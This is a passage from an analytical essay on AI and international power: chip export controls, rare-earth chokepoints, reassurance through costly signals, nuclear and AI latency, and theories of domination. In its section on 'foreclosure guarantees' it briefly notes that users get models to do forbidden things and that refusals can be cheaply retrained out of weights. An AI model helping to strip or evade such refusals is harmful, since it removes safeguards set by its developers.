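A government has this power only if it has legal authority over the hub and the victim lacks a good alternative. The hub may have grown for entirely commercial reasons, so a country can acquire the power to coerce before its government has thought of using it.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The rules also cover many chips made abroad, because Taiwanese factories use American software and equipment. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said a few weeks earlier that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The United States was using its lead in chip technology to preserve its lead in AI. This was denial rather than coercion, since it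 wasn't offering to lift the rules in return for a change in Chinese policy. But China had not attacked anyone, so the case shows that a leading country doesn't always wait for a war before it uses an advantage.

The American government later used the chip rules to bargain. In 2025 the Trump administration first stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue. In December the president said that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent.

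China has its own chokepoint. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars, missiles and wind turbines. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced large new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May. In October China announced wider controls, under which a foreign company would need Beijing's permission to sell another foreign company a product containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This requirement closely resembled the American rule on foreign-made chips.

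Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, but at the end of October he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April licences. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The United States was far ahead in AI chips and had much stronger armed forces, but neither advantage supplied the magnets it lacked. Both governments used the power they had, and each stopped when the other's retaliation became expensive.

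Using a chokepoint also gives the countries it hurts a reason to find alternatives. Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan were interrupted during a dispute over islands in 2010. Japan then invested in an Australian mine and reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90 per cent to about 60. American chip controls have likewise pushed China to spend heavily on making its own chips. A leading country that wants to keep this power for an emergency therefore has some reason not to use it in ordinary disputes, although an opponent who knows this may still expect the country to use it in a serious one.

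Models are a weaker chokepoint than chips. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China and other unsupported countries in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from such countries, wherever they operate. These restrictions depend on location and ownership rather than citizenship, so a Chinese citizen living in London could use Claude, while the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could not. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, most companies in allied countries could not use it either.

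The restrictions seem to have worked poorly. According to the American agencies, Chinese companies were still distilling American models after OpenAI began blocking access. Chinese customers could also use domestic models that were only months behind. A cutoff would be more serious for a country with no AI companies of its own if every developer of a much better model refused to serve it, or if its government had built its tax system around one of those models.

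### China's record abroad

Britain and the United States have used their advantages more widely than China has. People who doubt that China would dominate distant countries point out that it has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, and one defence treaty, with North Korea. It spends about 1.7 per cent of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share, and promises never to use nuclear weapons first. It has rarely tried to overthrow a distant government, whereas the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all did so in the twentieth century.

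The lists in *Standoffs* fit this picture. They contain 15 American threats and only three Chinese ones from 1964, when China first tested a nuclear weapon, to 2001. The Chinese threats were all against neighbours (two against India and one against Vietnam), and all failed.

China has been less peaceful close to home. Since 1949 it has fought American and South Korean forces in Korea, India in 1962, the Soviet Union in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. It took the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974 and has never ruled out using force against Taiwan, which it regards as part of China. Even if China attacked only its neighbours, countries such as Vietnam would still be at risk. China has also fought far away, though some people claim it never has. In the early fifteenth century the Ming admiral Zheng He fought a king in Sri Lanka and took him to China as a prisoner.

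The more general objection is that a country's past conduct reflects what it was capable of at the time. For most of the period since 1949, China's navy could not have fought across an ocean. Its reach has grown with its means: its first aircraft carrier entered service in 2012, and it opened its base in Djibouti in 2017. The steady share of national income it spends on its military is also misleading, because its economy is about 15 times as large in dollars as it was in 2000. The United States took the Philippines, Puerto Rico and Guam from Spain in 1898, though three years earlier a European could have called it a peaceful country that had a tiny army and kept to its own continent.

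This objection works against confident predictions of restraint, but it can't by itself support a prediction of conquest. If a country's conduct before it becomes strong is no guide to what it will do afterward, then China's conduct so far doesn't show that it is secretly aggressive either. We would have to rely on a general theory of how strong countries behave, and the same theory would predict aggression from an American government with a large lead in AI.

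The political scientist Taylor Fravel found that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often accepting less than half of the land in question, and had used force in six. It was most likely to fight when it thought its position in a dispute was getting worse. If that pattern continues, China might be more dangerous over Taiwan when it expects to fall behind in AI than when it is comfortably ahead. But a China that was ahead could also take the island with less risk, and we can't infer much about that situation from the older cases.

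China's history gives Americans a reason to doubt that it would try to conquer them. That history is much less reassuring for Taiwan, and it isn't reassuring for buyers of rare earths.

### What would the winner do?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks that people who want to win the AI race have not said what winning would allow them to do. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he supposes that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. Once China knows that AGI is possible, it declares an emergency and starts to copy it. In the meantime, the United States would have millions of AGIs. It could hack Chinese laboratories to sabotage them, bomb them, or buy China off by selling it the technology. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth before China caught up.

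Gwern adds that the person recommending a plan would not be the one carrying it out, and a government might prefer something easier when the time came. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Gwern accepts that this could in theory have preserved American supremacy, but says it "was never going to happen" and so was no use as a plan. He also dismisses asking the AGIs for a solution, since they might recommend an option that people had already rejected.

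Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes that a coalition of democracies use a temporary lead in AI to gain military superiority and restrict its rivals' supply of chips. The coalition would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined it. Under this plan, its rivals would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing. The Baruch Plan was a similar bargain, and it failed partly because the Soviet Union would have had to trust the Americans while they still held the only atomic bombs. A larger lead would let a coalition put more pressure on its rivals, but it would also make the coalition harder for them to trust.

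A country may also use the time its lead gives it to prevent harm. If it had a dangerous hacking model first, it could repair its own software before others got one, as the makers of Firefox did with Mythos Preview. This requires a lead of only months and threatens nobody. It would justify seeking a modest lead in cyber operations, but not a race for permanent supremacy.

Gwern's question applies to China too. Those who fear a one-year Chinese lead should say whether Beijing would invade Taiwan, disable American laboratories or do something else, and why it would accept the risks. If none of these is likely, China may leave its lead largely unused, as the United States did with its nuclear monopoly in 1946. But the question is less helpful if the leader can use the first year to extend its lead, as the United States has tried to do with export controls on chips.

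### Can a leader promise restraint?

Even a country that intended to do nothing terrible with a lead in AI would want its rivals to believe that, since they might otherwise attack while they still could. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure its rivals even if it had AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. Reassurance is difficult because an aggressive government would make the same promises as a restrained one.

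They apply the theory of costly signals, which are actions that a government would be unwilling to take if it were lying. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 500 by subjugating its rival later, but would lose 100 in a preventive war now. The leader can try to reassure the rival in several ways.

| Arrangement | Leader's payoff if it subjugates the rival | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 50 now, whatever it does later | 450 | -50 |
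| Loses 50 if it breaks its promise | 450 | 0 |
| Loses 600 if it breaks its promise | -100 | 0 |

The rival learns nothing from the first arrangement, because the aggressive leader would gladly give up 50 to avoid the war and gain 500 later. The second fails because the penalty is too small. Only the third works, because it makes aggression unprofitable. It doesn't reveal the leader's intentions, since the aggressive leader would sign it too, but that leader would then have a reason to keep its word.

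Nobody knows how to set such a penalty. Patell and Guest call one obstacle the power shift problem. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made ten times richer, and other countries' disapproval would matter less to a government that no longer needed their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it benefited them. The other obstacle is the type shift problem. Even if a promise is sincere, the leaders who made it may be replaced, or they may want different things once they have more power.

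Some measures would need no new technology. The government could appoint officials known for restraint, let more members of Congress see its most secret weapons programmes, or require consultation with them before an attack. Depending on its wording, though, a consultation requirement could miss some attacks. The proposed War Powers Consultation Act of 2014 covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Drones acting without soldiers might win before it applied. A covert operation might also escape, because the president can limit reports on it to eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances.

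AI companies could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how their systems should behave. If the systems reliably refused to help with conquest, the government would lose that option. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. But users often get models to do things their makers forbid, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove such refusals by retraining. To trust the guarantee, a rival would also have to be sure no secret model existed. Even a model that followed its specification and refused to design weapons might do research that somebody else used to build them, or help train a successor without the restriction.

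Their more speculative proposals try to make the penalty automatic or put it out of the leader's reach:

- In an escrow arrangement, the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy them. But an American government strong enough to subjugate China might also be able to seize the chips, and would care less about losing them.
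- An active shield is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. It would reassure others only if most of the arsenal worked this way, and each side would try to deceive it. A weapon that switches itself off outside a certain area would be simpler, because it needs to know only where it is.
- Under automatic degradation, a first strike would trigger damage to the attacker's own assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. An enemy might then try to fake evidence of a strike.

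Patell and Guest compare the last idea to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which allowed United Nations sanctions to return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But the United States suffered no similar penalty when it left the agreement in 2018. Strong countries are usually better at imposing automatic punishments on weak ones than at accepting them, and the proposals would require the strongest country to accept one.

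They acknowledge that such measures are far outside current policy and might not reassure a rival that was certain of both American supremacy and American aggression. But real governments are less certain, so partial reassurance may be enough. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that America will get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that America would then destroy China's independence. Together these give China a 10 per cent chance of losing its independence. If it values its independence at 1,000, the expected loss from waiting is 100, and a preventive war that would cause a loss of 80 looks worthwhile. If American promises reduce the last probability from 40 to 20 per cent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 50 and China should not attack.

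The measures are written for the United States, and Patell and Guest leave open how other countries would adapt them. China would find some of them harder, because it has no independent legislature to oversee its leaders and no free press to expose a broken promise. It has made a comparable promise since 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first. Outsiders found this easier to believe when China had a small arsenal and kept most warheads apart from its missiles, because a surprise attack would have been difficult. China still makes the promise, but it is building hundreds of new silos and putting more missiles on alert, which would make the promise easier to break.

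## How much security does capability held in reserve give?

China had a nuclear deterrent even when it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, because an attacker had to expect Chinese crews to fit the surviving warheads and fire them later. Some countries have no warheads, only the means to make them, and hope this will make their rivals cautious. If it does, a country might also be safe without deploying the most advanced AI, as long as it could deploy it quickly in an emergency.

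### Why time matters

A country that can arm quickly can punish an attacker later, or build defences before the attacker has finished. It may also be able to take back whatever the attacker seized. Suppose an attacker would earn 10 a year from a seized oilfield and spend 30 on the war. The attacker loses 20 if the victim needs one year to arm and retake the field, but gains 20 if the victim needs five. The victim ends up equally strong in both cases, so whether the attacker profits depends on the delay.

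The United States had an enormous industrial reserve in 1941. In 1944 its factories built about 96,000 aircraft, more than Japan built in the whole war. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned his government that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. Japan attacked anyway, hoping the Americans would settle instead of fighting a long war. The reserve helped the United States win the war but did not prevent it, and more than 100,000 Americans died.

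### Japan and the bomb it has not built

Political scientists have closely studied one kind of reserve, nuclear latency, which is the ability to make nuclear weapons without having made any. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, looks for plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, because obtaining this material is the hardest part of making a bomb. He and his collaborators identified about 250 such sites, some only laboratories, in 33 countries since the 1940s.

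Japan has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants. It also owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of this is in Britain and France, but the part in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could build a crude bomb within a year. In his opening chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann mentions other estimates that range from less than six months to two years.

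Some Japanese officials see the country's ability to build nuclear weapons as a form of protection. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, said that it had "very great defensive deterrent functions". An unnamed defence official said Japan would probably start building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil, even one without a nuclear warhead. As vice-president, Joe Biden also used the possibility to press China, telling Xi Jinping that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight" if China did not help to restrain North Korea.

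Fuhrmann describes three ways latency might deter. A country can threaten to build a bomb if another state attacks it (deterrence by proliferation). It can threaten to build a bomb and then use it (deterrence by delayed attack). Or it can come so close to a bomb that its rivals aren't sure whether it already has one (deterrence by doubt). Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, wondered whether Iraq might use a nuclear device on his troops. Iraq had no such device. It had begun a crash programme the previous August and hoped to have a bomb by April, but the ground war started on 24 February and was over in four days.

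The main weakness of latency, as Iraq's failure shows, is that the attacker may win, or destroy the nuclear plants, before the defender has a bomb. Fuhrmann therefore thinks that a country needs a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, and that its rivals must know about it. In the early 1980s Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb as fast as Argentina, but only Argentina was working on the material for one, so other governments worried about Argentina and not Belgium.

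The stakes must also be high. Nobody would have believed that Japan would build a bomb because Russian military planes briefly entered its airspace, as they did in January 2006. And the country must convince its rivals that it won't build a bomb if they leave it alone, since otherwise they have no reason to hold back. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that countries trying to extract concessions from Washington can have too little latency for it to believe their threat to build a bomb, or too much for it to believe their promise not to.

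### Does latency make countries safer?

Fuhrmann tested his theory on pairs of rival countries between 1946 and 2010. He measured how similarly the two voted at the United Nations, and how this changed after one of them acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant. If that country was not racing to build a bomb, the rivals' votes became 8 to 12 per cent more similar for at least six years, but if it was, they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar.

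Votes at the United Nations are weak evidence about safety, but Fuhrmann's other results support the same conclusion. Latent countries that showed restraint had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Countries that raced to build a bomb got much less reliable protection and ran a significant risk of preventive attack. Fuhrmann compared similar pairs of countries statistically, but this can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a government that chooses restraint may also be easier to get on with in ways nobody has measured.

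Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, had been much more pessimistic, finding that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They too defined latency by enrichment and reprocessing plants, and compared it with a range of military and bargaining outcomes.

The findings of the two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Suppose a country without latency has a 10 per cent chance of a crisis each year, and that latency lowers this to 8 per cent if the country shows restraint but raises it to 14 per cent if it races for the bomb. If two-thirds of latent countries show restraint, the average chance across all latent countries is still 10 per cent, and a study that doesn't separate the two groups will find no effect. This wouldn't explain Mehta and Whitlark's finding that latency attracts coercion, however, and their warning that latency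 would probably harm Iran has held up well.

### Iran's failure

By October 2023 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). At first this capability seemed to help Iran. American officials worried that pressure would lead Iran to expand its nuclear programme, and this worry probably contributed to their restraint when Iran's allies attacked American forces. In the spring of 2024, Iranian officials began to threaten openly that Iran would build a bomb if Israel crossed certain lines.

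Israel struck Iran in April and much harder in October. It left the enrichment plants alone, which *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* attributes more to American pressure than to the deterrent effect of Iran's latency. In June 2025, when a new American administration did not urge the same restraint, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and the United States joined in. A second joint operation, which began on 28 February 2026, killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, according to NUS Middle East Institute's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*.

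In the meantime, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and destroyed air defences around Iranian nuclear sites. With its other defences collapsing, Iran relied more on its ability to build a bomb, so it secretly did more of the research needed for one. This gave Israel a stronger reason to attack at a time when it had less retaliation to fear.

According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions and should have deterred these attacks. But two months before the June strikes, Fuhrmann (2025) had pointed out in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to get a bomb. His theory can therefore explain why deterrence failed, but this is little help to a government planning its defence, because it can't be sure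 how its enemies will interpret its restraint.

Iran's most highly enriched uranium, stored in deep tunnels, survived the June strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* concludes that air strikes alone can't eliminate a nuclear programme like Iran's. But the surviving uranium did not prevent the second attack. Zimmt (2026), in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, reports that the strikes have strengthened calls within Iran to reconsider its policy of stopping short of a bomb.

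In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) still thinks Japan, Germany and the Netherlands are well placed to benefit from nuclear latency. All three are American allies, so it is hard to know how safe latency would keep them without those alliances.

### What an AI reserve would consist of

Most of a country's AI reserve would be in everyday use. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists what a country needs to build and run advanced systems, including chips, electricity, cooling water, data and skilled workers. Some of these take longer to obtain than others, and the slowest determines how soon the country can use the rest. Stockpiled chips are of little use to a government that has to wait four years for a power station. Older data centres may also need new wiring and liquid cooling before they can use the chips.

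Model weights are the easiest part of an AI reserve to store, since a copy of an open model fits on a few hard drives. But the country would also need engineers who could adapt the model to its power grid or air defences, and they would have to practise in peacetime.

Plutonium stays usable for decades, whereas an AI chip is outdated within a few years. Keeping many chips idle would therefore be wasteful, and a government might do better to arrange to borrow commercial ones. The United States already does this with aircraft. Airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet promise to provide the armed forces with planes in an emergency and get government business in return, and their planes carried troops to the Gulf in 1990. A government that owned 2 per cent of its country's computing capacity, and had contracts for another 30 per cent in a crisis, could have 16 times as much within days, although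 banks and shops would have to manage with less.

Such contracts are less useful if the computers are abroad. Clancy and Naugle compare a country that depends on foreign AI to one that flies its planes from borrowed aircraft carriers, which the owner can take back. They propose measuring a country's AI sovereignty partly by the share of its computing power that it controls itself. But a high share can be misleading. A country that controls 4 of its 10 units of computing power scores 0.4, and a country that controls its only unit scores 1. If foreign suppliers cut both off, the country with the lower score would still have four times as much computing power as the other.

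### How AI differs from the bomb

Nobody knows how long it would take to turn AI capability held in reserve into military strength. Even estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear bomb differ by more than a year, although engineers have understood how to make one since 1945. No country has yet had to convert its commercial data centres into a defence against a rival with better AI, so forecasters have no experience to base an estimate on.

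The rival may also improve in the meantime. This matters less for nuclear weapons, because a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki would still destroy much of a city today. But suppose a country needs 12 months to match its rival's current AI, and the rival's capability doubles every four months. When the country is ready, its rival will be eight times as capable as it was at the start. The country's new system might still be good enough to guide a drone to a lorry, because lorries don't get much harder to hit, but it might be useless for protecting a network against the rival's latest hacking model.

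A reserve deters only if rivals can see it, and AI capability is harder to show. In the early 2000s North Korean officials handed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a glass jar containing plutonium, and told him and the other American visitors that they had now seen North Korea's deterrent. The visitors had learned that North Korea could make the material for a weapon, though they had not seen a weapon. A government could show visitors its data centres, but they would learn only how much computing power it had. To prove more, it might have to reveal a weakness that a rival could then repair, as with any cyberweapon.

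Data centres are also easy targets. Iran could hide uranium and move centrifuges, but a large data centre can't be moved and uses a lot of electricity. Clancy and Naugle mention that Iran has already used drones to attack data centres. A country could keep copies of its model weights in many places, including allied countries, but it would still need somewhere to run them.

An AI reserve does have one advantage over nuclear latency, because the threat to use it is easier to believe. A country that builds a bomb may face sanctions and lose allies. No treaty stops a country from training a better model, so it could carry out that threat with little political backlash. But a rival has much less to fear from another country's good model than from its first nuclear weapon. For now, an AI reserve is probably more useful for limiting the damage from an attack than for deterring one.

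### Is it enough to keep up?

Bauschard thinks democracies need enough technological, economic and military strength to deter aggression and defend themselves. If China builds better drones, the United States needs drones and defences that can counter them, but it doesn't need to lead in every kind of AI.

Nuclear weapons are the best example of a capability that can be sufficient without being superior. In the 1960s, analysts working for Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry. Another 400 would have destroyed hardly any more. As long as enough of its warheads would survive an attack, the United States did not need more than the Soviet Union had.

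In other fields, how much capability a country needs depends on how much its rival has. Delaney argues that no particular level of AI would automatically give the United States supremacy over China, because supremacy depends on the gap between them. If Chinese systems always stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would be unlikely to lose its power. By this reasoning, a country in second place can be safe if it stays close behind the leader.

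One argument for seeking a lead anyway is that governments can't measure the gap exactly. If a government's estimate of its rival's progress could be wrong by six months, it may be six months behind when it thinks the two are level. To be confident it isn't behind, it would have to aim for a six-month lead. Its rival could reason the same way, but they can't both be ahead.

A short lead also lets a country repair its software before a rival can attack it, as the makers of Firefox did. Suppose two countries have equally good models, which find the same flaw in a program on the same day. The attacker can exploit the flaw after two days, but the defender needs 30 days to repair every copy of the program. The defender is exposed for 28 days, so to prevent this it would need its model 28 days before the attacker. If it could make the repairs in five days, it would need a lead of only three days.

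A country therefore needs no lead to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it needs a lead of weeks or months to protect software that it can repair quickly. The case for a much larger lead depends mainly on a fast takeoff, in which the gap could grow much wider while the country behind was still putting its reserve capability to use.

### Countries that cannot lead

Most countries can't choose between these policies, because they have no prospect of leading. Clancy and Naugle expect countries without their own AI to be at a disadvantage and to face the risks of depending on foreign suppliers. But in their model a country can use foreign systems, data centres and workers to grow beyond its own limits. It then has to decide what to keep at home.

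Suppose a country's economy uses 100 units of computing power, most of it abroad, and that its hospitals, power grid, banks and armed forces need 5 units to keep going in an emergency. If it owns those 5 units, stores a good open model and trains people to run it, it can survive a cutoff for a twentieth of the cost of full independence. It would still lose a lot of income, and its stored model would gradually fall behind.

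Switzerland has gone somewhat further. In September 2025 its public universities released Apertus, an open model they had trained on a public supercomputer. It was well behind the best commercial models, but building it gave Switzerland a group of people who know how to train one. Smaller or poorer countries could share a data centre and its staff, though they would have to trust the host country not to keep the computers for itself in a crisis.

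Some middle powers also have something that the leaders need. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to stop selling or servicing the machines that print the most advanced chips. A cutoff would take effect slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already had. The Dutch government also isn't entirely free to decide who gets the machines, since the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China.

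Countries that face the greatest danger often have the smallest reserves. Fuhrmann thinks Poland's prospects of gaining leverage from nuclear latency are bleak, because it has no enrichment or reprocessing plant. He doesn't expect Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania to benefit soon either. These four countries could store open AI models and train engineers, but they might not have time to use them. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month. A small country next to a much stronger one needs defences that are ready within days, or an ally that already has them.

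## Is being at another country's mercy a harm in itself?

Poland and Estonia have a strong ally in the United States, but they can't make it stay. A president could withdraw American protection or demand something in return, and neither country could do much about it. Some philosophers think a country in this position has already lost something important, even if its protector never lets it down.

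### The kind master

Philip Pettit, the best known of these philosophers, calls his idea of freedom republican because he takes it from the Roman republic. The Romans contrasted the free person with the slave. The slave of a kind master might go where he liked and say what he thought all his life, but he was still a slave, because the master could change his mind at any moment and nobody would stop him. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) gives the modern example of a worker whose employer could fire her for speaking out about the government but happens not to mind, so she says what she likes at election time. Pettit thinks she isn't free, because she is speaking with her employer's permission.

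Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, making it more burdensome, lying about it, or credibly threatening any of these. "At will" means that nothing checks the power, whether or not its holder is a good person. A judge can send people to prison, but she has to follow the law and a higher court can overrule her, so she doesn't dominate them the way a slave-owner dominates a slave.

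Pettit thinks people don't need complete protection from one another's power, only enough to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. People can be dominated without knowing it, but whoever has power over them must know. Suppose a government has an AI model that could shut down a neighbour's power grid. If the government knows this and keeps it secret, it already dominates its neighbour, although a secret weapon wins few concessions. It doesn't yet dominate its neighbour if it hasn't discovered what the model can do.

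### From people to countries

In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit extended the argument to states. A state that represents its citizens acts for them, so anyone who can interfere at will in its decisions has power over them too. The dominating party may be another state, a multinational company or an international body. In *What is a Free State?*, Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni argue that globalisation has given states and other organisations new opportunities to dominate states. AI companies may be one such type of organisation. Anthropic's choice of which partners could use Mythos Preview affected other countries' security, but most of those countries had no say in it.

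Pettit thinks only states that represent their people can claim this freedom from other states. *The Domination of States* objects that anyone who dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, because this domination takes away their power to decide what kind of state to have. If so, the Chinese people could complain of American domination even though they can't vote the Communist Party out.

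Finland prospered next to the much stronger Soviet Union during the Cold War. It kept its democracy and market economy, and its income per head rose from about three-fifths of Britain's in 1950 to roughly the same as Britain's in 1990. But its politicians took care not to offend the Soviet Union. When Moscow disliked a new Finnish coalition in 1958, it withdrew its ambassador and suspended trade talks, and the coalition resigned within months. Moscow rarely had to go that far, because Finnish parties learned which coalitions it would accept.

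A country that prospered under a rival's unused lead in AI would be in a similar position if the rival could interfere at will. Whether the rival could do so depends on more than the size of its lead. If the United States had a working nuclear deterrent, it could punish an attempt to conquer it, so China would not dominate it in decisions about its survival, even with far better AI. China might still dominate it in smaller matters, such as whether American companies' networks kept running, because nobody would believe a nuclear threat over those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that domination comes in degrees, so a country that fell behind could lose only some of its freedom.

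A promise of kindness would not restore that freedom, since the rival could break it, but a check on the rival's power might. Pettit suggests that weaker states should band together and work through international bodies. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that if the people are strong enough to resist their government, they are also strong enough to dominate any individual. The same objection applies to alliances of states. Suppose a leading country has a strength of 100 and ten weaker ones have 12 each. Together the ten have 120 and can resist the leader, but any nine of them have 108 and can dominate the tenth. Still, nine governments would have to agree before they could bully the tenth, while the leader needs nobody's agreement, so the alliance would probably reduce domination without ending it.

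### Power or probability?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think republicans have misunderstood the rival, liberal view of freedom. On that view, people are unfree to the extent that others prevent them from acting. Republicans object that this makes the slave of a kind master free, since nobody is stopping him from doing anything. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains Carter and Kramer's answer, which is that a person's freedom today depends partly on the probability that someone will interfere tomorrow. Most masters interfere sooner or later, so most slaves are very unfree on the liberal view too.

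Pettit has replied that a slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master, because flattery makes interference less likely. But Carter and Kramer argue that a slave who has to flatter has lost some of his options. He can insult his master or escape a beating, but not both. The government that dropped its tax on foreign software was in the same situation. It could pass the tax or be confident that its hospitals' AI would keep running, but perhaps not both.

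Carter concludes that the two definitions of freedom lead to very similar judgements about who is freer than whom and whether someone has become less free. The judgements differ when someone has the power to interfere but is very unlikely to use it. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily subdue his neighbours but only wants to live alone. Kramer thinks the neighbours lose almost no freedom if there is almost no chance that the giant will interfere. For Pettit, they still depend on the giant's goodwill. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer accept that the slave's unfreedom then depends on probabilities and contingent facts, which Pettit finds inadequate.

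*Freedom and Domination* (2024) asks whether people who fear an attack that may never come are responding to a real fact, their exposure to uncontrolled power, or are just too averse to risk. Kramer can stipulate that his giant is gentle, but no government can be sure of a rival's intentions, and the rival's leaders will change. A government planning for the next thirty years therefore has good reason to worry about a rival's power, even if it prefers Carter and Kramer's definition of freedom to Pettit's.

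### Exposure and inferiority

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, doubts that mere exposure to someone's power is a wrong. Almost anyone could harm almost anyone else. A stranger on a railway platform could push you under a train, but you aren't his slave. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, answers that domination requires a lasting inequality of power built into society, and the stranger has no such advantage over you. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, replies that this is an account of social hierarchy, not domination. He thinks that people who complain of domination are confusing two complaints: that they aren't protected from invasion of their bodies or property, and that they rank beneath someone else.

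The first complaint applies easily to a country that has fallen behind in AI, because its citizens may lack protection from hackers or drones. The second is harder to apply, because Kolodny thinks only individual people can be one another's inferiors. China could be stronger than the United States without any American ranking beneath any Chinese person. Having worse AI doesn't automatically create such a hierarchy, but a strong state can choose to create one. After the first Opium War, Britons in China became exempt from Chinese courts, so a shopkeeper robbed by a British sailor had to ask a British consul for justice.

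None of these arguments shows that domination makes a country materially worse off. Finns became richer and healthier while watching Moscow's reactions. On Pettit's view they had lost freedom, which is different from income, health or safety. It is also different from rank, since a country can rank below another without being at its mercy. On Carter and Kramer's view the loss depends on the probability of interference, so it mostly overlaps with exposure to harm. Domination causes a material loss if the rival interferes, or if the country spends money to protect itself, for example on spare data centres.

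People have often thought this kind of freedom worth making sacrifices for. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, preferred "self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". Pettit is willing to assume that the domination of a collective, such as a state, matters because of its effect on the individuals in it rather than for its own sake. If he is right, hurt national pride isn't enough to make domination a harm, and those who warn of Chinese domination should say which citizens would lose control of which decisions.

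### Would the Communist Party be a worse master?

On Pettit's definition, a slave is unfree whether the master is kind or cruel, but any slave would prefer a kind master. A country that can't avoid domination also has reason to care who dominates it. In an essay quoted by Transformer, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called China winning global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". He was arguing against safety regulation, and the claim served his industry's interests, but it may still be right.

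The case against China's Communist Party starts with how it governs at home. It has held perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in Xinjiang, where the police use cameras and phone-scanning software to decide whom to question. In Hong Kong the police arrested more than 10,000 people over the 2019 protests, and a security law imposed the next year ended most organised opposition. Chinese citizens have no peaceful way to remove the party, and in 2018 China abolished the term limit on Xi Jinping's presidency.

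AI might make a dictatorship permanent. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 270,000 staff and informers in a country of 16 million people, but they failed to save the regime in 1989. At the same rate, China would need more than 20 million people to watch its population. AI could read messages and monitor cameras in their place, and armed robots would fire on a crowd without the hesitation soldiers sometimes show. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that AI surveillance "might enable an unshakable totalitarian regime". But the paper adds that the winner of an AI race might not stay stable internally. A dictator would still have to trust the people who ran his AI.

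The Chinese Communist Party could make its dictatorship permanent without leading the world in AI, because a model a year behind the best could still read a billion people's messages. An American lead alone would therefore not prevent this. For everyone else, the danger is that China would gain an advantage so large that the party could extend its rule abroad, whatever it has done with its power so far.

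### American power seen from abroad

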